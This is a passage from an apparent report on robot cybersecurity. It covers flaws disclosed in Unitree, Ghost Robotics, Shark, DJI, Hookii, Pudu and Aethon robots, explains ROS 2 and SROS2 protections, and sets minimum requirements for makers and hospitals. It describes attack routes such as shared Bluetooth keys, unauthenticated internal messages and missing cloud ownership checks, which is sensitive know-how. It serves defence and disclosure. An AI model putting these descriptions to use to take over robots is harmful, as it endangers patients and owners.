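Some products omit most of these protections. In their March 2026 tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted connections from any Bluetooth device, with no pairing. The window cleaner also obeyed a recorded command when the testers sent it again, so an eavesdropper could reuse a command without understanding it. The team confirmed 16 commands, including movement, and concluded that a stranger could switch off the suction while the robot hung on a window. According to the data sheet for the robot's radio,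 the stranger could do this from about 70 metres away.

### UniPwn: one key for several models

The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots that are cheap by industry standards. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a group of flaws in them under the name UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected.

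These robots encrypted their set-up messages, but all of them used the same key, which Makris had published in July. The robots treated anyone with the key as an authorised user. They also didn't separate Wi-Fi details from commands, and they ran the set-up program with root access. They evidently didn't wait for anyone to press a button, since the attack worked on any robot in range. A single check done properly would have stopped the attack or limited the damage, but the robots failed all the first four.

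A key of this length has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess, but the robots shared one key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could unlock the rest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in a paper on the G1 that Makris and Finisterre co-wrote the same month, put the key's effective strength at zero and add the R1 humanoid to the models that used it. They also call the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, and their comparison with the industry average credits it with having no built-in secrets, which the shared key contradicts. The G1 did encrypt its configuration files, which they say most robots don't, but this didn't stop it from accepting root commands from a passer-by.

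The official severity score understates the problem. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), by the hacker group that published this part of UniPwn, gives the flaw an estimated 7.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs to be logged in. AHA! calls that condition somewhat misleading, because a related flaw made the login trivial to bypass. A hospital that repairs its equipment in order of score would have ranked this flaw too low.

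The researchers called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. The robots shared a key and required no button press, so nothing obvious would have prevented this. Suppose one of 20 such robots in a hospital were infected, and each infected robot took over one more every hour. The number infected would double hourly, and the attacker would control all 20 within five hours. But the researchers' published demonstration only made a robot restart. The spread from robot to robot was a sound inference from the design, and neither IEEE Spectrum nor AHA! reports a test of it.

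The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated on 20 July that a repair might take years. It then stopped answering. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. AHA! checked the recent updates on 7 October and confirmed that they did not fix this flaw.

It is hard to tell from the public records when, or whether, Unitree repaired each model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists G1 and H1 software up to version 1.4.4 and Go2 and B2 software up to 1.1.8 as vulnerable. These limits probably show where testing stopped rather than the last vulnerable version, because 1.4.4 and 1.1.8 are the newest G1 and Go2 versions that AHA! tested. The H1 and B2 limits seem to be based on those of the other two models.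 That would be reasonable, because all Unitree models use software from a common origin with two main branches, according to NVD, the American government's vulnerability database.

Later reports give some reason to doubt that the problem has been fixed. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, describes an investigation in which Benn Jordan got a robot dog to execute commands through its Wi-Fi password. The article appeared in May 2026, eight months after UniPwn, although Jordan's robot may have had old software. In October, OffSeq's *A security vulnerability has been detected in Unitree Robotics Unitree Go2* (2026) reported a critical flaw in Go2 software up to version 1.1.11.4. This separate flaw also lets outside data run as operating system commands.

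*PT-2025-39519*, an undated entry on UniPwn by the security firm Positive Technologies, lists no fixed version and suggests turning Bluetooth off for now. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches gave IEEE Spectrum the same advice and also recommended an isolated Wi-Fi network, but added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real". If he is right, ordinary owners had no proper way to protect themselves. The exposed organisations included the Nottinghamshire police in Britain, who had begun testing a Go2. Makris says that he tried to warn them before going public and that they ignored him.

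### UniBLEed: a better key, given to anyone who asked

On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, who also worked on the March tests of consumer robots, published two more flaws under the name UniBLEed. They affect software up to version 1.5.2 on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that universities and laboratories use. Either flaw gives an attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking.

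INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists three missing safeguards behind the flaw that attackers can exploit from the local network. A gateway program passed messages from anyone on the network into the robot's internal message system without requiring a login. The robot kept a secret key in a file that every program could read. A function for giving documents to the robot's chatbot did not check where it saved them, so an attacker could put a program where the robot would run it.

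INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the Bluetooth flaw. The design was better than the one UniPwn had exposed, because a nearby device could obtain a robot's key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. But the cloud decrypted it for anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, a stranger could use the Wi-Fi set-up program, which had two old faults. It did not check the length of its input, and it ran with root access.

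The attacker needed a valid Unitree account to get the key, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). INCIBE's statement that the attack needs no pairing or credentials is therefore slightly too strong, although accounts were free, so this requirement would not have delayed anyone for long.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could, among other things, spy through the microphones and cameras, tamper with the robot's movement, and disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

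Laflamme tested the spread from robot to robot, which the UniPwn researchers had not published, but he used only two G1s in one room. Nobody has shown the attack passing along a chain of robots, or through the walls and radio noise of a real building. The attack also relied on Unitree's cloud for each new robot's key, so the company could block it centrally. A worm based on UniPwn would not have needed the cloud, so Unitree would have had to update every robot to stop it.

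Unitree handled this report much better. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, about two months after learning of the problem and before Laflamme published. Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal. Paganini puts Laflamme's reward at $5,000 and Modern Robotics puts it at $6,700, perhaps because of a later payment.

The fix for the robot itself is less certain. In late August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a fixed version existed. HOL, a company that sells protection for AI tools, checked the CVE record on 11 October and found no fixed version listed and no known attacks. Modern Robotics reported on 4 December that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, should block the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked it. Owners should install it, although their only assurance that it works comes from the maker.

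The cloud repair is not enough on its own. Someone who has a robot's key, or whose account is still linked to the robot, can exploit the Bluetooth flaw if the robot runs the old software. That person might be a previous owner, a rental customer or a technician who has changed jobs. The cloud repair also does not fix the flaw that attackers can exploit from the local network.

### The Vision 60: control without a login

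Bluetooth set-up is not the only local way in. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams, and its operator steers it over Wi-Fi from an app. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory of 27 July, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of that app:

| Flaw | Missing safeguard | Effect | Severity (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
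| CVE-2026-12989 | A login | Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi can watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-12990 | A check on who joins a session | Someone with a modified app can watch the video and give some commands while the real operator notices nothing | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Proof that messages are genuine and unaltered | Someone on the local network can disconnect the operator and prevent the operator from taking back control | 8.7 |

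Adding a password would fix only the first of the three vulnerabilities. An attacker who can alter messages in transit could let the operator log in and then interfere, so the robot has to verify every message, not just the login, and reject messages that someone has recorded and resent. CVE-2026-12991 is arguably the worst of the three for people near the robot, because an operator would normally take back control when a robot starts behaving oddly.

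An attacker has to be on the robot's own Wi-Fi to exploit the missing login. But INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory on an older version from the previous October, reported that the app contained Wi-Fi and remote login credentials that an attacker could extract. The robot also gave a network address to any device plugged into its ports, so a stranger could attach a small Wi-Fi transmitter and then connect from a distance. Because the control messages had no encryption or authentication, anyone who recorded them could impersonate the operator's tablet. The robot can receive these messages over a mobile network as well as Wi-Fi, so the impersonator might not have to be nearby.

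There is no public sign of a repair for the three newer flaws. INCIBE's July advisory says that nobody has reported a solution. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026) still carried that wording for the session flaw after NVD modified its record on 24 October, and Modern Robotics repeated it for all three on 4 December, but both rely on INCIBE and are not independent checks. Ghost Robotics may have told only its military customers about a repair, but a civilian buyer should assume that the flaws remain until the company shows otherwise. OpenCVE gives the session flaw a less than 1% chance of exploitation and lists no known attacks, which is mildly reassuring for a typical owner but less so for one whose robot guards something valuable.

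### Past the radio, into the robot's message system

A command that arrives by radio must pass through the robot's internal message system to reach the motors. In many robots this system is ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System. ROS 2 normally delivers messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard for passing data between programs.

DDS lets programs find one another without a central directory. When a program starts, it announces itself to the local network. Other programs with the same domain number reply, and they exchange lists of the topics they publish and subscribe to. If one program publishes speed commands and another subscribes to them, and both use the same data format, DDS connects the two without requiring either to prove its identity. The domain number separates groups of programs but does not restrict access, because any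 program on the network can join a domain by using its number.

Engineers can plug in a new laser scanner, and the planning program finds it within seconds. But if the robot's internal messages also reach the Wi-Fi, a stranger's laptop can join just as easily, and the example robot's motor program cannot distinguish the laptop's speed commands from the planning program's.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, several versions of the Unitree Go2's software accepted internal messages from anyone on the same network, without authentication or authorisation. An attacker could use one of these messages to store a program on the robot that would remain after a restart. The program would run with root access the next time the user pressed a certain button on the controller, unaware that this would start the attack.

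*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that Laflamme and a colleague bought the robot themselves and spent seven days on it. They found a second route through the phone app. The app stored ready-made movements in a file on the phone, and the robot accepted that file even after someone had altered it. When a robot accepts whatever its app sends, its security depends on the security of every phone that has the app installed.

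An intruder on an open message system can also listen. In their 2025 paper on the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the robot's internal messages were unencrypted and that anyone on the same part of the local network could collect sound, video and laser scans from them. On a hospital ward, the video would show patients, and the robot would give no sign that it was being intercepted.

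### What SROS2 adds

ROS 2 has for years had optional security features, which DDS supplies and a set of tools called SROS2 turns on. SROS2 creates a certificate for each program, which is a digital identity card signed by an authority that the robot's builder controls. Programs check each other's certificates before they exchange anything, so a stranger's laptop without one cannot join. They can then encrypt their messages and detect tampering.

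The builder also signs a list of what each program may publish and receive. For a simplified version of the example robot, the list could look like this:

| Program | May publish | May receive |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Pictures | – |
| Laser scanner | Distances | – |
| Planner | Speed commands, position | Pictures, distances, wheel readings, jobs |
| Cloud link | Jobs | Position |
| Motor driver | Wheel readings | Speed commands |

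Each of the five programs could publish or receive each of the six topics, which makes 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 possible permissions. With security off, everyone has all 60. The list grants 12 of them. An intruder who takes over the cloud link can still send the robot to the wrong ward but can no longer send a speed to the motors. An intruder in the camera program can still supply false pictures, because the list controls which topics a program may use, not whether its messages are true.

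The builder must also set ROS 2 to enforce these rules. In its permissive mode, a program that has no security files still starts, but without protection. That helps during development, but on a finished robot it could leave a program unprotected without anyone noticing.

The G1 EDU had a gateway program that carried messages from the network into DDS. Such a program needs a valid certificate to work, so SROS2 would have accepted its messages as genuine even when a stranger had written them. A gateway therefore has to check who is sending each message before passing it on, and it should have very few permissions of its own.

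A 2022 study by Deng and colleagues demonstrated weaknesses in SROS2's architecture. A March 2026 paper led by Mayoral-Vilches, who also helped to propose SROS2, cites that study and work by Sakib and colleagues on autonomous vehicles. Sakib's team showed that an attacker who corrupts software before the builder installs it can steal the stored keys and interfere with the vehicle's control. The 2022 findings concern the tools as they were then, and a builder should not assume that every weakness remains or that the developers have fixed them all.

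SROS2 is still worth enabling despite its weaknesses, because even imperfect protection would have been a large improvement for the Go2 and the Vision 60. The Go2 did not check its messages at all, so attackers needed neither stolen keys nor a weakness in the security tools. According to INCIBE's 2025 advisory, the Vision 60 ran ROS 2 without authentication by default.

Encryption takes time, and some engineers worry that it will slow a robot's reactions. The effect depends on the length of the delay. If encryption delayed each speed command by a hypothetical 5 milliseconds, the example robot would travel 7.5 millimetres further at full speed before it responded, which hardly matters. A delay of 100 milliseconds would add 15 centimetres, and the maker would have to lower the top speed or fit a faster computer.

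The delay from encryption depends heavily on the amount of data. A speed command is perhaps a few dozen bytes. A camera like the G1's, with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 30 pictures a second, produces about 187 million bytes a second before compression, at three bytes per pixel. DDS lets the builder choose the protection for each topic, so the speed commands could still have full protection even if the camera stream had too much data for the robot's computer to encrypt. The maker should measure the delay on the actual robot, with all its programs running, before citing it as a reason to leave anything unprotected.

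### Whether research robots have to stay open

The best argument for open defaults comes from research laboratories. A doctoral student may need to read every message in a robot, replace its planning program and connect a home-made sensor in one afternoon. Certificates and permission lists slow this work, and a small mistake in them can stop a program from communicating for no obvious reason. ROS2 Tutorial's *Cybersecurity*, a teaching page based partly on its author's experience, says that central IT departments often don't or can't manage robots, because measures such as firewalls and antivirus software could make the robots less effective or impractical.

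These drawbacks justify letting the owner open the robot, but not selling it open to everyone. The maker can ship the robot closed and let the owner open it by logging in and using a switch behind the panel. The robot would then show clearly that it was open, and the owner could close it again before taking it out of the laboratory. Researchers could instead keep the security on and issue themselves a certificate with every permission, which would let them read and change whatever they liked while keeping strangers out.

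An open default is also risky because robots get put to new uses. The G1 EDU is a research model, but a laboratory may show it to visitors in a lobby, and the Go2 went from hobbyists and researchers to a police force. New users often don't know which settings the previous users relied on. A forgotten setting may let a passer-by steer the robot if the default is open, whereas with a closed default it takes a researcher an afternoon to fix.

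Supporters of openness are right that owners need enough control to protect their own robots. The Unitree owners who would have had to hack their machines to secure them lacked that control. Independent researchers found most of these flaws by buying a robot and analyzing its software, and a maker that locked them out would mainly be hiding its mistakes. A maker can block strangers from accessing a robot and still let its owner inspect it, turn off its radios and replace its keys.

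### The minimum for local access

These failures lead to eight minimum requirements. Each failure could have let a stranger nearby take control of a robot or spy through it, and a competent maker could add the missing safeguard using established methods.

| Minimum requirement | Failure behind it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up opens only after someone acts at the robot itself, and closes soon afterwards | UniPwn worked on any affected robot within Bluetooth range | Maker; the installer confirms that it has closed |
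| Every robot has its own key, and only its owner can obtain it | UniPwn's shared key; the cloud step in UniBLEed | Maker |
| The robot checks the length and content of all set-up data and never runs it as a command | UniPwn and UniBLEed | Maker |
| The set-up program has no root access | UniPwn and UniBLEed | Maker |
| Every screen, app and port that can control the robot requires a login | Vision 60, in both advisories | Maker; the hospital manages the accounts |
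| Nobody can join or take over a session without the operator's knowledge | Vision 60, hidden second session | Maker |
| The robot verifies every control message and rejects altered or repeated ones | Vision 60, operator shut out; the window cleaner's repeated commands | Maker |
| Internal messages need authentication and permissions for each program, and gateways check outside senders | Go2 message flaw; G1 EDU gateway | Maker; the installer adds certificates for local equipment |

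Internal messages need encryption if they leave the robot's casing and contain pictures, sound or maps of the building. Encryption is not a minimum requirement for messages that stay on a cable inside the casing, because an eavesdropper would have to open the robot to read them, and authentication and permissions do more to protect the motors.

A hospital that already owns a robot without these safeguards can temporarily reduce the risk by turning Bluetooth off after set-up and keeping the robot on a separate network. However, the owner may not have access to the necessary settings, and a technician may reverse them at the next visit. These measures would also do little to protect a robot like the Vision 60, which creates its own Wi-Fi network and lets anyone on that network take control. The hospital should leave such a robot switched off until the maker repairs it.

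## Cloud accounts and control of whole fleets

An attack through the maker's cloud works from any distance and may reach every robot the cloud serves, while an attack over Bluetooth or a robot's own Wi-Fi needs a person or a transmitter close to the robot. A hospital can do little about flaws in the cloud, because it cannot inspect the maker's servers.

### From the porter's phone to the motors

Suppose a porter uses the phone app to send robot 17 to Ward 4. The request goes to the maker's cloud, which passes it to a message broker. This is a server that sorts messages into named channels and delivers each one to whoever subscribes to that channel. Robot 17 receives its orders on one channel and reports its position, battery level and pictures on another. Each stage needs its own check:

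| Stage | Check | Effect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phone to cloud | Is this login genuine and still valid? | A stranger can pose as the porter |
| Inside the cloud | Does this hospital own robot 17, and may a porter give this order? | Any customer can command any robot |
| Cloud to broker | May this sender use robot 17's command channel? | Anyone connected to the broker can give orders |
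| Broker to robot | Does this key open only robot 17's channels? | One robot's key opens every robot's channels |
| Robot to motors | Is the order genuine and recent, and does it respect the robot's own limits? | The robot obeys whatever arrives |
| Robot back to phone | May this account see this robot's pictures and position? | Strangers can watch the ward |

A login identifies the user but doesn't establish which robots that user may control. Pudu, a Chinese company, makes delivery and cleaning robots for restaurants, offices and hospitals. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports that Pudu's cloud checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the user owned the robot, so any user could send any robot anywhere. Unitree's cloud also failed to check ownership when it gave out the keys to its humanoids.

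The broker needs particular care because a subscriber can usually request many channels at once. This helps a fleet manager monitor 200 robots, but the broker must reject the same request from a single robot or customer.

### Shark: a certificate that worked on other robots

Every Shark robot vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to SharkNinja's cloud, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, SharkNinja never restricted a certificate to the vacuum that carried it. Someone with one vacuum's certificate could therefore read messages from other Shark vacuums in the same AWS region (a separate cluster of data centres) and send them commands. The vacuums ran text from the cloud as operating system commands with root access, without checking it first.

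A researcher who calls himself tokay0 tested this on vacuums he had bought. He took the certificate from one, used it to take control of a second vacuum of a different model, and watched its camera feed. Using his own vacuums let him show that one robot's certificate could control another without intruding on a stranger's home, but the test can't show that every Shark model was equally exposed.

He also watched one AWS region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) gave a reply connected with the command feature. Tom's Hardware says they answered a "command probe", which suggests that he sent them something, while Modern Robotics says only that they were seen on the network. On either account, a reply shows that a vacuum was online and probably had the feature. Nobody reports that he ran a command on any of them, so 673,816 is not a count of hacked robots.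 It also doesn't measure the whole fleet at risk, because it covers only one region for one day.

SharkNinja was slow to fix the flaw. The researcher says he reported it on 1 March 2026 and published it in mid-July, after the company had missed its own target date. SharkNinja fixed its cloud on 20 July, 141 days after the report and about a week after publication. Owners did not need to install anything, and Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

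### DJI Romo: one customer treated as the owner of thousands

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding tool to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then connected using his own robot's token, a piece of data that proves a user has logged in. The server did not limit the token to his robot, so thousands of other robots appeared as well.

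The best evidence is in The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, because its reporter watched a live demonstration. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. To check whether the AI tool had invented the robots, the reporter gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. The program correctly showed it cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, then produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

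The reporter did not see Azdoufal drive a stranger's robot or look through its camera, because DJI had already blocked both. Azdoufal says he had tested them earlier with a friend. DJI accepts that its servers failed to check permissions properly, but describes access to live video as a "theoretical potential". The demonstration showed that one customer could read other people's data, but the evidence that he could steer their robots is mainly his own account. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) and Fortune (2026) give a rounder figure of nearly 7,000 vacuums, but both retell the same discovery without independently confirming it.

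DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the robots' messages. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, calls this "true and beside the point". Encryption protects a message on its way to the broker, but it does not stop the broker from sending the message to the wrong customer.

DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and repaired it with updates on 8 and 10 February, again without any action by owners. The first update missed some of its servers. DJI told The Verge that the issue was resolved, and about half an hour later the reporter watched thousands of robots report in. It is therefore worth having outsiders check a maker's claim that it has fixed its cloud.

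DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found no evidence that customers' data was misused, though the company's earlier statement to The Verge allowed for a handful of possible exceptions. The later statement also lists three security certifications that the Romo already held, so a buyer should not take a certificate as proof that a service checks ownership. Vineeta Sangaraju of the security firm Black Duck, quoted in Security Boulevard's *That Time a Software Engineer Had Dominion Over 7000 Robot Vacuums* (2026), says that basic testing should have caught the fault early. Such a test needs little more than two accounts and two robots. The tester logs in as one owner and tries to reach the other's robot.

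### Hookii: one login for every lawnmower

Shark's vacuums had separate certificates, but when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested consumer robots, they found that every Hookii lawnmower contained the same login for the maker's broker. The broker also still had its default administrator login. With these logins, the team could see 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them.

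The figure covers robots connected at the time, so the fleet may be larger. As with Shark, it counts robots that an attacker could have reached, and the paper does not describe moving a stranger's mower. The researchers found an unexplained outside connection that had lasted 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They traced it to a Slovenian internet provider but not to a person. It may have belonged to another researcher or someone working for Hookii, but if it was an intruder's, nobody had noticed it in that time. The researchers tried to contact the company and do not report that the problem was fixed.

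Each robot needs its own key, because a broker cannot enforce separate permissions when all its robots log in as the same user. But separate keys do not protect a fleet unless the cloud also checks what each key may access. Yarbo, which makes robots that mow lawns and clear snow, had used shared logins, and TechSpot reports that Andreas Makris, one of the UniPwn researchers, could see data from around 11,000 of its robots. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026) warns that removing the shared logins would not be enough, because the cloud did not check which robots a user or device was entitled to reach. Even a customer's valid login could therefore give access to the whole fleet.

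Yarbo says it has since given each robot its own certificate, which the robot uses to obtain short-lived logins, and tied the app's permissions to the user's account. That is the right combination, although the description is the company's own.

### Aethon: the same failure in hospitals

An early warning of these problems came from Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines, meals and supplies around hospitals and take orders from a server that is normally on site. In December 2021, a researcher from Cynerio, a hospital cybersecurity firm, noticed odd network traffic from a lift at a customer's site. The researcher traced it to the robots' server, which showed maps of the building and pictures from the robots' cameras without requiring a login.

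Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes five flaws in Aethon's TUG Home Base Server, which controls the company's robots. The server relied on security checks that ran in each user's browser and did not repeat them itself. Attackers control their own browsers, so they could skip the checks. *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rates the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10 because it let someone with no login take control of the robots. Another flaw let a stranger create administrator accounts.

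The customer had not connected its server to the internet, but Cynerio found several hospitals that had, and says it could have controlled their robots from its own laboratory. An intruder could have set a robot's speed, made it call a lift, or opened the drawers that hold medicines. Cynerio lists access to medical records among the possible effects, but Aethon told CyberScoop, in *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*, that its system does not handle sensitive data. Aethon's description seems too narrow, since the camera pictures alone could show patients.

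Aethon released a corrected version of the server software, checked the firewalls at every site and updated each hospital's system before Cynerio published its findings. Some robots also needed a new operating system. Neither company found evidence that anyone had attacked the robots through these flaws.

### The reach of a compromise

In all of these cases, the reach of the compromise depended less on how the attacker got in than on how many robots accepted the same credentials. A stolen robot key exposes one robot if the key is unique and its permissions are correct, and the whole fleet if either condition is not met.

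Suppose the maker of the example robot has 200 robots, 25 in each of eight hospitals. Cynerio's Daniel Brodie gives a similar size, two to three dozen, for a typical fleet of TUGs.

| What the attacker holds | Robots within reach |
|---|---|
| One robot's own key, with correct permissions | 1 |
| One robot's own key, without permissions (Shark) | 200 |
| A key shared by the whole fleet (Hookii) | 200 |
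| A key shared by one hospital's robots | 25 |
| One hospital's administrator account | 25 |
| The maker's fleet manager | 200 |

A shared key is also more likely to be stolen, because a thief can take it from any robot. If the chance of someone extracting a given robot's key in a year is 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), a key shared by 200 robots has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of leaking. This exposes an average of 0.18 × 200, or about 36, robots a year. With unique keys and correct permissions, the average is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2 robots, so the shared key exposes about 180 times as many. After a theft, a shared key has to be replaced on every robot, whereas a maker can cancel a unique key without affecting the other robots.

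In a hospital, the reach also includes the lifts and doors that the robots can operate. The maker cannot improve the last row of the table by issuing keys more carefully, because the fleet manager needs permission to command everything.

### Limits that hold when the cloud fails

An intruder who breaks into the fleet manager can change any rule it enforces. Limits therefore have to be enforced somewhere else, such as on the robot, in the hospital or on a separate server with its own administrators.

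For example, the maker could cap fleet-wide commands by requiring a signature on every sensitive command, such as steering by hand or changing which doors a robot may open. A separate signing server would sign commands for at most 20 robots in any ten minutes, and the robots would reject anything unsigned. An intruder in the fleet manager could reach 20 robots at once and 20 more after ten minutes. If staff cut the connection after 15 minutes, the attack would have reached 40 robots instead of 200. Stop commands should be exempt from the cap, since a hospital may need to halt every robot immediately.

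The cap would not stop an intruder who misused ordinary jobs, for example by sending 25 robots to the same corridor during a fire. A small server in the hospital could prevent that by limiting how many robots may enter each corridor.

Caps delay an attacker, which helps only if somebody notices the attack. The Romo case should have been easy to spot. Each robot sent a message about every three seconds, so the owner of one robot would normally receive about 180 in nine minutes, but Azdoufal received more than 100,000. Pudu's cloud accepted requests that named up to 20,000 shops at once and didn't limit how often a user could repeat them. *Molekule Air purifier* (zuernerd, 2026) found that a maker of air purifiers also set no limit on requests from each user and had no alarm for mass access, although its cloud provider supplied monitoring tools.

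Local confirmation protects against orders that are dangerous even when sent to a single robot. For the example robot, these include opening the medicine drawer away from a ward, steering by hand near patients and letting the maker's engineers log in. The robot would wait until someone beside it pressed a button or entered a code. It would check this itself, because an intruder could forge a confirmation sent through the cloud. After Makris's discovery, Yarbo promised to allow remote diagnosis only once the owner had authorised it. Hospitals should keep the list of such orders short, because nurses who have to confirm every delivery will soon press the button without looking.

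A remote command must also be unable to override someone standing next to the robot. TechSpot reports that Makris could restart a Yarbo machine even though its owner had activated the emergency shutdown.

Finally, the robots need to be able to work without the cloud. Otherwise, a hospital that learns of a break-in has to choose between leaving the intruder connected and stranding its robots. A robot with a stored map can finish its delivery or return to its dock offline. The hospital must also be able to cut every route to the cloud, including any mobile modem, or the intruder may stay connected.

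### Whether central control is worth the risk

Cloud services let makers fix flaws faster. SharkNinja and DJI each fixed their flaws for every owner at once, and Pudu finished its repair two days after first replying to BobDaHacker, but Aethon had to make its repairs hospital by hospital. Central control also lets a maker search one set of records for signs of misuse, which few hospitals could do as well.

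The advantage of central repair is smaller than it looks, because the flaws that SharkNinja, DJI and Pudu repaired quickly were in their own clouds. A robot that took commands only from inside the building would not have had those flaws. Central repair is also quick only once the maker starts work. SharkNinja took 141 days, and BobDaHacker's first reports never reached the right people at Pudu because the company had no working address for such reports. BobDaHacker at first accused Pudu of ignoring the warnings, but withdrew the accusation after a meeting.

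A fleet server kept in the hospital controls a few dozen robots instead of thousands. But each hospital then has to protect and update its own server, and some of Aethon's customers had left theirs open to the internet. A small hospital with two IT staff may well be safer using a cloud service run by a competent robot maker.

The cloud should assign routine jobs, monitor for faults and distribute repairs, while decisions that could injure someone should stay in the robot and the hospital. This keeps most of the benefit, because repairing robots quickly doesn't require being able to steer 200 of them at once. The extra cost is reasonable for robots that open medicine stores and move among patients, but a separate signing server would be hard to justify for a few slow machines that carry linen through a basement.

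### The minimum for remote control

| Minimum requirement | Failure behind it | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's servers check every request for the right to use that particular robot | DJI Romo, Pudu, Aethon | Maker; the hospital keeps its accounts up to date |
| Every robot has its own key, which opens only its own channels and which the maker can cancel separately | Shark, Hookii, Yarbo | Maker |
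| The robot enforces its own limits on remote orders and never runs them as operating system commands | Shark | Maker |
| No fleet server accepts connections from the open internet without a secure gateway | Aethon | Installer, or the maker for its cloud |
| Something outside the fleet manager caps sensitive commands to many robots and raises an alarm | The reach of a stolen fleet manager | Maker; the hospital names someone to respond |
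| Dangerous actions need confirmation at the robot, and no remote order can undo a local emergency stop | Aethon's medicine drawers; Yarbo's restart | Maker; the hospital helps to choose the actions |
| The hospital can disconnect the cloud, and the robots can still return to a safe place | The choice between an intruder and a stranded fleet | Maker; the hospital practises it |

The cap applies only where one fleet manager commands enough robots to overwhelm the staff on duty. If the hospital has enough porters to take over urgent deliveries, continuing normal robot deliveries while the cloud is disconnected is best practice rather than a minimum requirement.

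## Software updates and the repair of known flaws

SharkNinja and DJI fixed their faulty ownership checks on their own servers, but a flaw in a robot's software remains until the robot receives an update. Because an update can replace almost any safeguard, including the login checks and the speed limit, the robot must be able to verify that the update came from its maker.

### How a robot recognises genuine software

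The maker computes a hash of the new software, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the file. The maker then uses a secret signing key to turn the hash into a signature. Every robot carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who copies it from a robot cannot use it to sign a fake update. The robot computes the hash of the file it receives, uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and installs the file only if they match.

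According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in cars, an update package usually contains a program and a manifest. The manifest gives the program's version, the computer it is meant for and a rollback counter. The signature covers both the program and the manifest, so nobody can relabel an old program as a new one.

Software needs to be checked after installation as well as during it, because an intruder with root access can alter it later. The electric scooter in *Design of the Secure Smart Scooter with Automatic Lane Detection* (2026) has a start-up program that nobody can change, which runs after every reset and verifies the main software before letting it start. On the example robot, this check should finish before the motors get power.

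Old software poses a different problem because its signature remains valid. Suppose version 12 of the example robot's software has a flaw and version 13 repairs it. An attacker could send the robot version 12 and then exploit the flaw. *FAARM* (2025), a design for graphics processors, prevents this by accepting only software with a higher version number than the last one it accepted. That rule is too strict for a robot, because the hospital may need version 12 back the same day if version 13 makes the robots stop in doorways. The maker can instead use a separate counter that rises only when a release repairs a security flaw, or it can combine the old movement software with the repair and sign the result as version 14.

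None of this fully protects a robot that an attacker can take apart. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on controls built into AI chips, interference with the power supply can make some unprotected chips accept unsigned software. But an attacker has to do this to each robot separately, whereas a forged update could reach all 200.

### Why a checksum is not enough

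A checksum is a short number computed from a file to reveal accidental damage. CRC16, a common type, has 65,536 possible values, so a randomly garbled file has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. It does not protect against forgery, because computing it requires no secret, so anyone who alters the software can attach a new checksum that matches.

In their March 2026 tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no signature check on the updates of two robots, but the evidence for each differs. In a direct test of the HOBOT window cleaner, the update service accepted harmless, unsigned test data over Bluetooth from a device that had not logged in. The team does not report starting the robot with altered software, so the test does not show that the robot would have run it. HOBOT's official updates also travel over an unencrypted web connection. The team says someone in control of the network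 could potentially replace them, but does not describe trying this.

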